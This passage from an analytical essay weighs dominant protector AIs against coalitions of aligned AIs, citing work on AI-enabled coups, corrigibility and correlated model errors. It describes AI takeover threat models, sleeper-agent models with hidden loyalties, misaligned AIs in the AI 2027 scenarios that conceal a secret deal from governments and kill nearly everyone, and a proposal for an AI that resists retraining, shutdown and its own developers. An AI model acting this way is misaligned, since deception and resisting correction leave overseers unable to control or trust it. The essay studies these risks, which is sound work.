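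Their AIs seek power for themselves. A protector would face the same inequality, and it would also have to disable rivals that had not yet harmed anyone, some of them belonging to other governments. A system scrupulous enough for people to trust might refuse to do this. The United States was in a comparable position from 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, until it lost that monopoly in 1949. Bess recalls that Bertrand Russell argued publicly for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and that the Truman administration did not want to build an empire by force. Goertzel saw one other route, in which the strongest governments install the protector together, but this would take more cooperation than they have shown so far.

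A small lead might become a large one if AI speeds up AI development. The size of the lead depends on how fast ability doubles. If two systems follow the same path two weeks apart and ability doubles every two days, the leader is 2⁷ = 128 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every 90 days, the leader is only about 11 per cent more capable.

The slower figure is probably closer, for several reasons. Training a new flagship model has usually taken months, although developers can improve the software around a model much faster. Each equal gain in performance has tended to require more computing power and research than the last. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build, however capable the designer is. Even a large lead in intelligence has to be turned into control. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take longer than a few weeks, but breaking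 into rivals' computers and corrupting their models might not. Computer security could therefore decide whether anyone becomes dominant. However, a laboratory that secures its systems against a hostile AI also makes it harder for a protective AI to disable a dangerous one.

### How close the leading developers are

The leading developers are now very close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the top two models are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. A month earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first, with Google close behind.

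Other rankings disagree about which system is ahead. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65 on the company's own index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. If the leader changes with the choice of test, no system has the kind of lead that dominance would need.

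Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight score on 3 December. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cyber skills, which would matter most for a quick attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

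As a rough illustration using these figures, suppose that a defence takes three days and the closest rival is two weeks behind. The inequality then requires the leader's attack to take less than 17 days. Against developers of open-weight models, who are 93 days behind, the attack could take just under 96 days. A leader that needed a month could therefore overpower those developers but not its closest rival, and it has to overpower every rival to be dominant.

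The illustration could be wrong in either direction. Test scores may not measure the ability to disempower a rival, and today's models are probably far from having that ability. None of the six that Hong tested met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. Developers also keep some models private. Raschka points out that they may have reached these scores internally before they released anything, so the true gap between the leaders might be larger or smaller than the public one.

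### Noticing, stopping and having a reason to act

A dominant AI with surveillance like the nanny's would notice an open attack at once. It would be harder to detect a developer training a rival in secret, or people losing their property through a long series of lawful steps, none of which looks like an attack. To catch that gradual loss, the AI would need a standard for how much is too much, and people disagree about that.

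A dominant AI would be best at stopping violations. Bess thinks a network of advanced AI could hack the systems that control nuclear weapons, so even an aggressor that had them might not be able to keep it out. A dominant AI would also be a stronger deterrent. If it imposed the penalty of 1 from the earlier example nine times in ten instead of four, the expected loss would be 0.9, well above the 0.5 to be gained by breaking the bargain. It would still fail to prevent some harms. A group that released a lethal virus could kill many people before any response, so the protector would have to catch such groups while they were still preparing, which would require even more surveillance.

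A dominant AI's reason to protect people is much less secure than the United States' reasons to free Kuwait. The United States had several separate reasons, and any of them might have weakened without removing the others. A dominant AI would have no rivals to reassure by respecting property, and in time it might have no use for human labour. It would protect people only because its goals required it to.

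### Everything rests on one system

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with a single winner is about as likely to be safe as the winner is to be aligned, which is one reason they prefer a world with many AIs. Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons in general: "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly run country may fall behind its competitors, lose people who move away, or reform after seeing its neighbours succeed. A singleton has no competitors or neighbours, so a bad one would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom thinks surveillance could make it permanent.

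The risk also grows over time. If a protector had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong each year, independently of other years, the chance of it going wrong at some point in Goertzel's 200 years would be about 18 per cent. At one in a hundred, it would be about 87 per cent. The yearly risk might fall as the system proved itself, but good behaviour before it became dominant would be weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could correct it.

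Goertzel thought that this danger was manageable. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. Because the goals might be imprecise, the nanny would also have to stay open to suggestions that it had misread them, though Goertzel admits that it could misread this instruction too. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel expected the nanny to be much easier to build because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. Its builders would still have to give it the right goals in the first place.

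AI development since 2011 supports the objection. Goertzel's confidence depended on systems whose designers write down explicit goals, and he conceded that the job could be harder if designers had only a weak understanding of how a system represents things. Today's leading models fit this harder case. Developers train them on huge amounts of data and shape their behaviour with rewards, and cannot simply inspect the models to see what goals have resulted.

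In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI nevertheless describes the model of that name as its best-aligned yet, much better at understanding what users want and at restraining its own behaviour. This is the company's own comparison with its earlier models, and the best of them can still be unsafe to trust with power that nobody can take back. A later version could also be less aligned than an earlier one, even when the same company makes both and is trying to improve.

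Testing before release may catch a bad version, but a developer can hold a model back only while the model cannot resist. Researchers disagree about whether alignment methods will keep up as systems grow stronger. Some think the remaining problems are fixable, while others want developers to stop training more powerful models. A protector would have to be more capable than any of today's systems and much more reliable.

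The close race between developers makes it harder to build a protector that people can trust. A developer that is two weeks ahead can spend only two weeks on extra safety work before its rival catches up. If making a protector trustworthy takes an extra year, a developer that wants to be first has to start with a lead of more than a year, persuade the others to wait, or go ahead with a system it does not fully trust.

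### What protection costs when it works

People would have to give up something even if their protector stayed aligned. The Compacts of Free Association, agreements between the United States and three Pacific island states, give some idea of what. The compacts with the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia took effect in 1986, and the one with Palau in 1994. The United States must defend the islands as it would defend itself. In exchange, it can keep other countries' armed forces out and block acts of the island governments that it judges incompatible with its defence duties. The islands also receive aid, and their citizens can live and work in the United States without a visa.

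This is a fairly good bargain for very small countries. Nobody has invaded them. They elect their own governments, have seats in the United Nations and conduct their own foreign relations, so they count as surviving states by Fazal's measure.

Palauans nevertheless had to give up a voting rule they had chosen. Their constitution banned nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters approved them, while the United States wanted its nuclear-armed ships to be free to visit. Palauans voted on the compact repeatedly during the 1980s, and each time a majority approved it but fell short of three-quarters. In 1992 they amended the constitution so that the compact needed only a simple majority, and it passed the next year.

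The Marshall Islands show how hard it is to hold a protector to account. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958, before the islands governed themselves, and some communities have never been able to go home. An agreement linked to the islands' 1986 compact with the United States settled all claims in return for a $150 million fund. The tribunal created under that agreement later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, most of which remains unpaid.

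A dominant AI would probably want a similar veto over other powerful AI systems. The veto would stop people from building or hosting any system able to resist the dominant AI, even one they wanted as a check or a replacement. The protector would judge which systems counted as a threat, much as Washington judges what is incompatible with its defence duties. A cautious protector might extend the ban to chip designs, research papers or ordinary software. People could then be unable to make the decisions that mattered most for their future, even if they kept their homes and parliaments.

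The islanders also have bargaining power that people under a dominant AI would lack. They can move to the United States or vote to end their compacts, though some of the defence terms can outlast a compact. China is another possible partner, and in 2024, when US officials were worried about its influence in the Pacific, Congress approved about 7.1 billion dollars for the three states over twenty years. A dominant AI would have no competitor to drive up its offer, so people would have to settle the terms of its protection before it became dominant.

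## Who commands a dominant AI, and what could bind it

Those terms would have to specify whose orders the AI follows. In Kuwait, the answer to the fourth test was reassuring because the United States depended on partners who would have objected if it had tried to stay. A dominant AI depends on nobody, so only its commanders or its own goals can keep it from becoming the threat itself.

### The obedience dilemma

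If a dominant AI obeys a group of people, that group can rule everyone else. If it obeys nobody, its makers cannot correct it when its goals turn out to be wrong. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this dilemma for AI that outperforms people at virtually every kind of intellectual work.

An AI with the wrong goals is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Sharadin doubts that this would lead to a takeover, since an AI might gain no more from extreme power than from a moderate amount, and seizing power has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system far stronger than people. An AI with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always benefit from more power. Another doubt is that AI systems may run on a collection of habits and never form a plan. But planning is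 so useful that developers will want it, and training could favour power-grabbing habits if they brought success.

An AI aligned with one group may protect nobody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligning it with everybody would remove this dilemma in principle. It helps less in practice, because the techniques that give an AI good goals can also give it bad ones. A little further training can undo a model's safety training, so anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could train it to pursue new goals.

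It also matters whether the AI's goals change with its group's wishes. If they do, the group can use it for a long campaign of conquest. If the AI keeps its original goals, it might defend a country for five years and then refuse to help the president cancel an election. But it would also refuse to let the president correct a mistake in those goals. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction from outside, a property called corrigibility, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever can correct an AI can also repurpose it.

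Developers could ease the dilemma by requiring several people to agree before anyone changes the AI's goals. Suppose each person decides independently, backing an abusive change with probability 0.2 and a needed correction with probability 0.8.

| Who must agree | Chance that an abusive change passes | Chance that a needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 80% |
| All of three people | 0.8% | 51% |
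| Any five of nine people | 2% | 98% |

A unanimity rule blocks nearly all abuse but also almost half of the needed corrections. A majority vote among nine people blocks more abuse than a single commander would and allows more of the needed corrections. This improvement disappears if the nine don't decide independently. Officials who owe their jobs to one president, or who all take advice from the AI they oversee, may all vote the same way.

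### Why rulers have needed so many people

Rulers have always faced a rough version of this check, because they needed help from many people who could refuse. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. Some call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest do not know how many of their colleagues oppose the coup.

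Refusal can also stop a coup that has nearly every other advantage. The plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in the streets of Moscow. But the KGB's special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even plotters who succeed need people to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions that military rulers in Ghana met such widespread discontent that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

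### Three ways to do without them

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this need for other people.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. This could happen without looking like a plot. For example, a government in a tense standoff might rush to buy robot soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program such robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

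AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the head. That generation would pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that an army had tested and bought. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 the three authors judged this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to slip into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. As AI systems take over the work of building AI, fewer colleagues will be in a position to notice.

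Finally, a few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest systems, most extremely by commanding a dominant AI. They might use these systems to break into an army's computers, design weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their political opponents. The paper estimates that by 2030, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

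The paper proposes rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and giving others enough power to resist anyone who breaks them. Models should follow the law and refuse to plant hidden loyalties. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so separate officers would each control a small group of machines, or several people would have to approve orders to a large one. Outside auditors would have access to a model's internals, training data and code so they could search for hidden loyalties. Developers would guard against their own senior executives as well as outsiders, and would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others could tell whether anyone had altered it. They would also share what they know about their strongest systems with employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties.

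One proposal is for armies to buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, but this may not be enough. Davidson says on AXRP that a coup might succeed if 10 per cent of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing. With five equal suppliers, one corrupt supplier would control 20 per cent, twice that share. The other suppliers would help only if their systems actively resisted. Designers may prefer military systems that do nothing when the law is unclear, since this seems cautious, but a plotter would rely on that inaction.

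A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. The authors still expect them to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. Nobody yet knows who will get that chance, so even powerful people have a reason to support limits now.

Most of the safeguards also require outsiders to keep up with the leading system. If one AI were dominant, its auditors would have weaker tools than its owners, and no other system could watch it on equal terms. Forethought therefore advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. It accepts that a single project could ease the race between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. But anyone who deliberately builds a dominant protector has to accept the conditions in which Forethought thinks a coup is most likely.

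### Power that shifts without a coup

A small group could also come to rule without breaking any law. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar described a gradual process in which a few companies and governments acquire the equivalent of millions of extra workers. They use this labour mainly to sway public opinion and strike favourable deals, with no need for robot armies. Meanwhile, most people lose their economic value, and AI-made content makes it harder for them to understand what is happening. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

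Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. Party insiders pick the candidates using AI tools from large technology companies, and the tools favour candidates who approve of those companies. Most voters have no job and choose whoever offers them the best benefits. They are getting richer, so few complain. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe, including whether they think AI systems deserve rights. The vote no longer decides much, but nobody has taken it away, so a guarantor that watched only for coups would not step in.

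Money would also buy power more easily than it does now, because copies of an AI system need only chips and electricity. A billionaire who wants to hire a million people has to find those with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and manage them all.

Qureshi objected that all earlier tyrannies eventually fell. Hadshar answered that rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single global power would have no rivals. Bostrom had the same worry about singletons. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, if such binding deals are technically possible.

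The remedies can work against each other. Audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a safeguard in the systems it sells to a government that might abuse them. Closer government oversight of companies also gives officials more power to misuse. Hadshar sees some hope because most people still have a little power and AI tools could help them act together, though plotters could use the same tools. Hadshar offers the scenario as an illustration and would not worry about such extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level.

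### A few human rulers or a misaligned AI

If a dominant AI went wrong, people could end up ruled by a small human elite or by the AI itself. Developers need some view of which would be worse, because making an AI more obedient tends to lower the risk of an AI takeover and raise the risk of a human one.

Human dictators have the same bodily needs as their subjects, such as breathable air and a tolerable climate, and they usually have families and want to be admired. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people flourish only under very specific conditions, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for them. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race between American and Chinese developers, ends with an AI killing nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, an outcome few human tyrants would want.

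Human rulers, however, can be cruel on purpose. Dictators have often gone to great trouble to make their enemies suffer, which an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to do. People who seize power are also unlikely to be typical of humanity. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even close allies, who normally limit what a dictator can do, and might stay in power indefinitely. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, might keep some concern for people even if its goals were not quite what its makers intended.

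The choice of design can depend heavily on this comparison. In an invented example, an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and a human takeover as a loss of *x*. An obedient design has a 5 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance of a human one, while a more independent design has chances of 15 and 4 per cent.

- Obedient design: expected loss = 5 + 0.2*x*
- Independent design: expected loss = 15 + 0.04*x*

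The two are equal when *x* is 62.5. Someone who thinks human tyranny would be half as bad as an AI takeover should choose the obedient design, but if they think it would be three-quarters as bad, they should choose the independent one.

People would lose their say whether human rulers or the AI itself took control, so the main difference is whether they would survive and could ever recover. They seem more likely to survive under human rulers, but history may make this look more likely than it is, because past dictators needed living subjects to work and fight for them, and a dictator with a dominant AI would not. Human rule could also lead to AI rule if plotters took power with an AI they wrongly believed to be loyal and then lost everything to it.

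### The rules developers give their models

Leading developers already have to choose how much their models should obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, highlights its rule that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also counts a takeover by a group of humans, including Anthropic employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

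This rule is meant to give machines a soldier's power to refuse orders. But soldiers decide separately, so a plotter who persuades one regiment may fail with the next. Copies of one model are likely to respond in the same way, so an argument or trick that works on one could work on all.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its own models, includes "red-line principles" that begin with a commitment to human safety and human rights. OpenAI is warier of letting models judge what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a reasonable worry about a company with more than a billion users, but limiting the models' judgment means relying more on whoever gives the instructions. The two companies differ in degree,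 since both companies' models follow most requests and refuse some.

Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec does much to bind the company that wrote it. Zvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not address who must approve changes, but also thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. An article in Lawfare argues that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. A comment quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises the problem of private models. Good public rules offer little reassurance if a company's research, security and lobbying depend on a stronger internal model that follows different rules.

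The wrong people could also end up in command. According to *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, it is extremely unclear how far Claude may go in resisting people who have, for example, stolen its weights. If Claude could only refuse, the thieves could retrain it, but if it could fight back whenever it judged its commanders illegitimate, people would be depending on that judgement to be right.

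Published rules still give employees and outsiders a standard to hold a company to, and they may stop an opportunist who lacks the access to remove them. But they cannot stop a company, or a government that controls one, from training a new model without them.

### A promise that the promiser cannot break

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson proposes a way to bind a whole government. Davidson thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. The middle powers are places such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have some influence over AI but are unlikely to catch up with the leaders. Davidson wants them to use that influence while they have it, above all their role in making chips and chipmaking equipment.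 They would offer to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for access to the best AI, and would have to be willing to turn to China if Washington refused.

If America's allies still fell far behind, their protection would be a superintelligence built to refuse to crush them. At a minimum, the United States would commit never to attack them or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. It could also promise to keep sharing its best AI and other technology. On an optimistic view, Washington would give up little. It could still grow as rich as it liked, and in return its allies would cooperate economically and not threaten its data centres.

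But an AI that only refuses to take part in an attack would not bind the United States, which could bypass the refusal in several ways. The AI would need more power to block each of them.

| What Washington might do | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Order an attack on an ally | Refuse |
| Retrain it or switch it off | Resist its own developers |
| Train a stronger AI without the rule | Prevent the training or defeat the new AI |
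| Pass a law cancelling the promise | Disobey the law |
| Bomb the AI's data centres | Survive an attack by the American military |

By the last row, the AI is stronger than the government that built it. Davidson accepts that a binding promise would require the United States to hand over military and political power permanently, and that this might seem insane to Americans. Such a promise also raises the other half of the obedience dilemma. The middle powers would be safe from the AI's commanders only because nobody could command it any longer, at least on this subject, so any mistake in its definition of "crush" would be permanent. That definition would have to settle, for example, whether an ally may face heavy sanctions or the kind of pressure Washington put on Denmark over Greenland.

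The middle powers would also find the promise very hard to verify. Inspectors might watch the training and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model in service was the one they had watched. They could still miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI were weaker. Even a perfectly honest model would protect nobody if American officials, perhaps with the help of other AIs, could overpower it later. Davidson compares checking whether they could to predicting who would win a civil war. The handover would probably be gradual, with no clear point at which people could no longer take control back, so neither the allies nor the Americans would know when the promise had become binding.

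One version of the proposal limits the promise to two years. Davidson suggests that this might cover a period in which AI improves very rapidly through better software alone, after which progress would depend more on chips and the allies would regain influence. A temporary promise is easier to accept and leaves room to fix mistakes. But the allies would still need the AI to withstand its makers for two years, and the plan fails if the United States uses that time to learn to make the chips itself. In the example of the two prizes, the guarantee would run out just before the later period began.

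Middle powers could instead support one superpower and hope for the best. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". The patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a hugely destructive war. If these outcomes were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, all three would happen about a third of the time. Even then, the middle powers would depend on the patron's goodwill, which is the problem Davidson's proposal tries to solve.

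A reader of the proposal objected that the main difficulty is aligning a superintelligence at all, and that it makes no sense to increase the risk of failure just to give some nations a larger share of the future. Davidson concedes that if there were more powers, they could race harder and fight more often. But the middle powers could also press the United States and China to slow down, and a political failure in one dominant country would do less damage if others could still resist it.

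### An enforcer that two rivals build together

In a related idea from *AI 2027*, the rivals build a new AI together so that neither has to trust the other's. By 2029 in the story, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence, and both have built up terrifying new weapons. Their AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. Under international monitoring, the Americans replace all the chips that ran their old system.

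The design is meant to make cheating more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. Suppose two equal rivals have each converted 30 per cent of their AI infrastructure to the new system when one of them breaks the deal. The cheat still has the other 70 per cent of its own infrastructure, but it faces the 30 per cent it converted plus all of its rival's. If each side started with a strength of 1, that is 0.7 against 1.3. The new AI would also search for data centres that either side had hidden.

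This works less well when the rivals are unequal. If one side is *S* times as strong as the other and both convert a share *r*, the stronger side can cheat and remain stronger as long as *S*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 + *Sr*, or equivalently, as long as *r* is less than (*S* − 1)/(2*S*).

| Strength of the stronger side | Share it must convert before cheating loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | 0% |
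| Twice its rival | 25% |
| Ten times its rival | 45% |
| 99 times its rival | 49.5% |

Infrastructure measures strength only crudely, but the pattern matters for anyone as weak as Davidson fears the middle powers will become. A country that produced 99 per cent of the world's output would have to give up almost half of its AI infrastructure before the arrangement restrained it. It could reassure the others by converting its share first, but they could do little to make it do so.

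The deal in AI 2027 is a sham. Both of the original AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between their goals, with no real concern for people. It behaves well for months while it gathers power, then kills almost everyone in 2030. The officials could confirm that the new chips were in place, but they had left the design to the AIs and had no reliable way to check what Consensus-1 wanted. AI 2027 stresses that guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than people is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story is therefore weak evidence that such a deal would fail, though it shows how one could pass an inspection and still be fatal. AI 2027 also says that building an AI to uphold a treaty will be easy only after somebody has solved superintelligence alignment.

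The outcome is better in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario based on the same story. Two misaligned AIs negotiate with a third, Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies. The three design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and a secret deal that gives the two misaligned AIs three-quarters of outer space. Elara-3 reports the secret deal to the White House, but the other two don't tell the governments that rely on them.

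To make the change, governments have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months, and it takes most of a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Consensus-1 keeps the bargain, and humanity survives with the Earth and a quarter of space. China's ruling party gets nothing, because its own AI secured a share only for itself, and the party later loses power to an American-led world government. People do well in this version because one of the three AIs negotiating was on their side and was strong enough that the other two preferred a deal to a fight.

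## Coalitions of human-aligned AI systems

A coalition would give people several allies like Elara-3. Each would be human-aligned, meaning it would protect people in general and not only its owners. None could overpower all the rest, and together they would stop any system that attacked people or took what belonged to them.

Police contain criminals in a similar way. An armed robber may be able to overpower one officer, but usually only the officer can call for help. Suppose a hostile AI begins breaking into the computers that run power stations. One coalition member detects the attack and sends the evidence to the others, which check it independently so that a single mistaken or dishonest member cannot start a fight. The members then fix the security flaws that the hostile AI is using, block its payments and shut down the data centres where it runs.

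If five AIs are equally strong and one turns hostile, it faces four opponents. But AI systems can multiply quickly, and a hostile AI that doubled its strength twice before the others noticed would match all four combined. The outcome would depend largely on how soon the defenders were ready, as it would in any attack by a leading AI on its rivals.

Coalition members also need a reason to act. Human allies often hold back, hoping others will do the fighting. Human-aligned AIs should do this less, because each would care about what happens to people as well as its own losses. AIs that each faithfully serve a different company or government would not share this motive, and might even go to war on their owners' behalf.

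### How many must be aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their preference for a world of many AIs with a thought experiment. In it, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have one chance in ten of a good outcome. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly share humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the second case because they would at least have advocates. They add that even if most AIs were misaligned, people might have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

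A few advocates may or may not be enough. The table illustrates this with five equally strong AIs, each aligned or misaligned independently of the others.

| What safety requires | Each AI aligned with probability 0.8 | Each AI aligned with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A single dominant AI is aligned | 80% | 10% |
| At least one of five is aligned | 99.97% | 41% |
| At least three of five are aligned | 94% | 0.9% |
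| All five are aligned | 33% | 0.001% |

The 94 per cent figure is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five AIs are aligned (about 20, 41 and 33 per cent). A coalition that needs a majority is safer than a single dominant AI when alignment is likely, but much less safe when alignment is unlikely, with a 0.9 per cent chance of a safe outcome compared with 10 per cent. In this thought experiment, therefore, the case for having many AIs holds only if a small minority of them can protect everyone.

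As the number of AIs grows, the chance that at least a given share of them are aligned moves closer to either 0 or 100 per cent. With a hundred AIs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 per cent, but the chance that at least twenty are is only 0.2 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not say how large their "critical mass" of aligned AIs must be, though the argument depends mostly on that number.

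The number of aligned AIs needed depends on the threat. One might be enough if a timely warning allowed people to protect themselves. If the aligned and hostile AIs had to fight, the aligned ones would probably need to be stronger. If any hostile AI could release a lethal virus before the others could react, all five would have to be aligned, and adding more AIs would only make people less safe.

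People could also die in a war between AIs that was not about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to take a single chance on one dominant AI. Suppose a dominant AI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and a coalition is safe except for a 1 per cent chance each year of a ruinous war. The coalition is safer over the first 22 years, after which the accumulated risk of war exceeds the 20 per cent risk that the dominant AI is misaligned.

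### Shared flaws

Five AIs may not give people five separate chances. If developers use similar data and methods, their systems could share the same flaw, so that either all are aligned or all are misaligned. Five would then be no safer than one, and every row of the table would read 80 and 10 per cent.

Today's leading models make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better, using pairs with a known answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each judged 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs correctly. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

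Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Five would be worth about 1.5, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.8. The votes show the same thing more directly. If three judges of this accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than one judge.

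Greater ability seems to make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

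These studies measure errors in judgment and forecasting, not in goals. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) examined values by comparing the choices of ten leading models in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. It found correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, and a correlation of 0.99 with 47 human participants. This is somewhat reassuring, since the models resemble one another partly by resembling people. But the comparison uses averages for ten broad values, which can hide disagreements in particular cases. The models' choices also matched the values they professed in a questionnaire poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, though people did only slightly better, at 0.41. The dilemmas also never give the models a chance to take power, which is where a dangerous flaw would matter most.

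Models differ in how they behave under pressure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested one model from each of six developers with requests designed to make them depart from their intended behavior. GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, while the other five models never did this in 500 cases. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models falsely claimed to be unbiased in an estimation task, while Qwen models explained how their values had biased their answers. A flaw in one developer's training will not always appear in another's, but these differences are not enough to justify treating the models as independent.

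A coalition could become more varied by admitting weaker members. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed group was still slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weaker systems would add little to a coalition in a fight, but they might notice something that all the strong members had missed.

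### Whether competition wears alignment down

AIs that start out aligned may not stay in the majority. Protecting people takes computing power and attention that a less scrupulous AI can use to grow. Suppose aligned AIs control 80 per cent of all computing power and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the others grow by 25 per cent. The aligned AIs would lose their majority after 34 years. If these were monthly growth rates, it would take less than three years. No AI has to change its goals for this to happen, though developers might also make their own systems less scrupulous to keep up.

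Competition can also reward cooperation. Groups that trade fairly and punish cheats often do better than individuals who fight everyone, and human kindness and fairness probably evolved partly for this reason. In the example, the aligned AIs could refuse to trade with systems that neglected people. If that pushed the other systems' growth below 20 per cent, the aligned share would rise. Intense competition also doesn't always leave a single type of winner. Plankton have competed for the same sunlight for hundreds of millions of years and are still extremely varied, partly because a species that becomes common attracts others that exploit it.

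Cooperation of this sort develops among parties that deal with one another repeatedly, remember past behaviour, have something to trade and are roughly equal in power. A group of AIs could meet all these conditions, but people whose work had lost its value would fail at least the last two. Competition might therefore produce AIs that were fair to one another and indifferent to people. They might likewise respect only one another's property. To prevent this, the aligned AIs would have to refuse to deal with any AI that did not treat people well, and do so while they were still too large a group to ignore.

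### Keeping AIs from colluding
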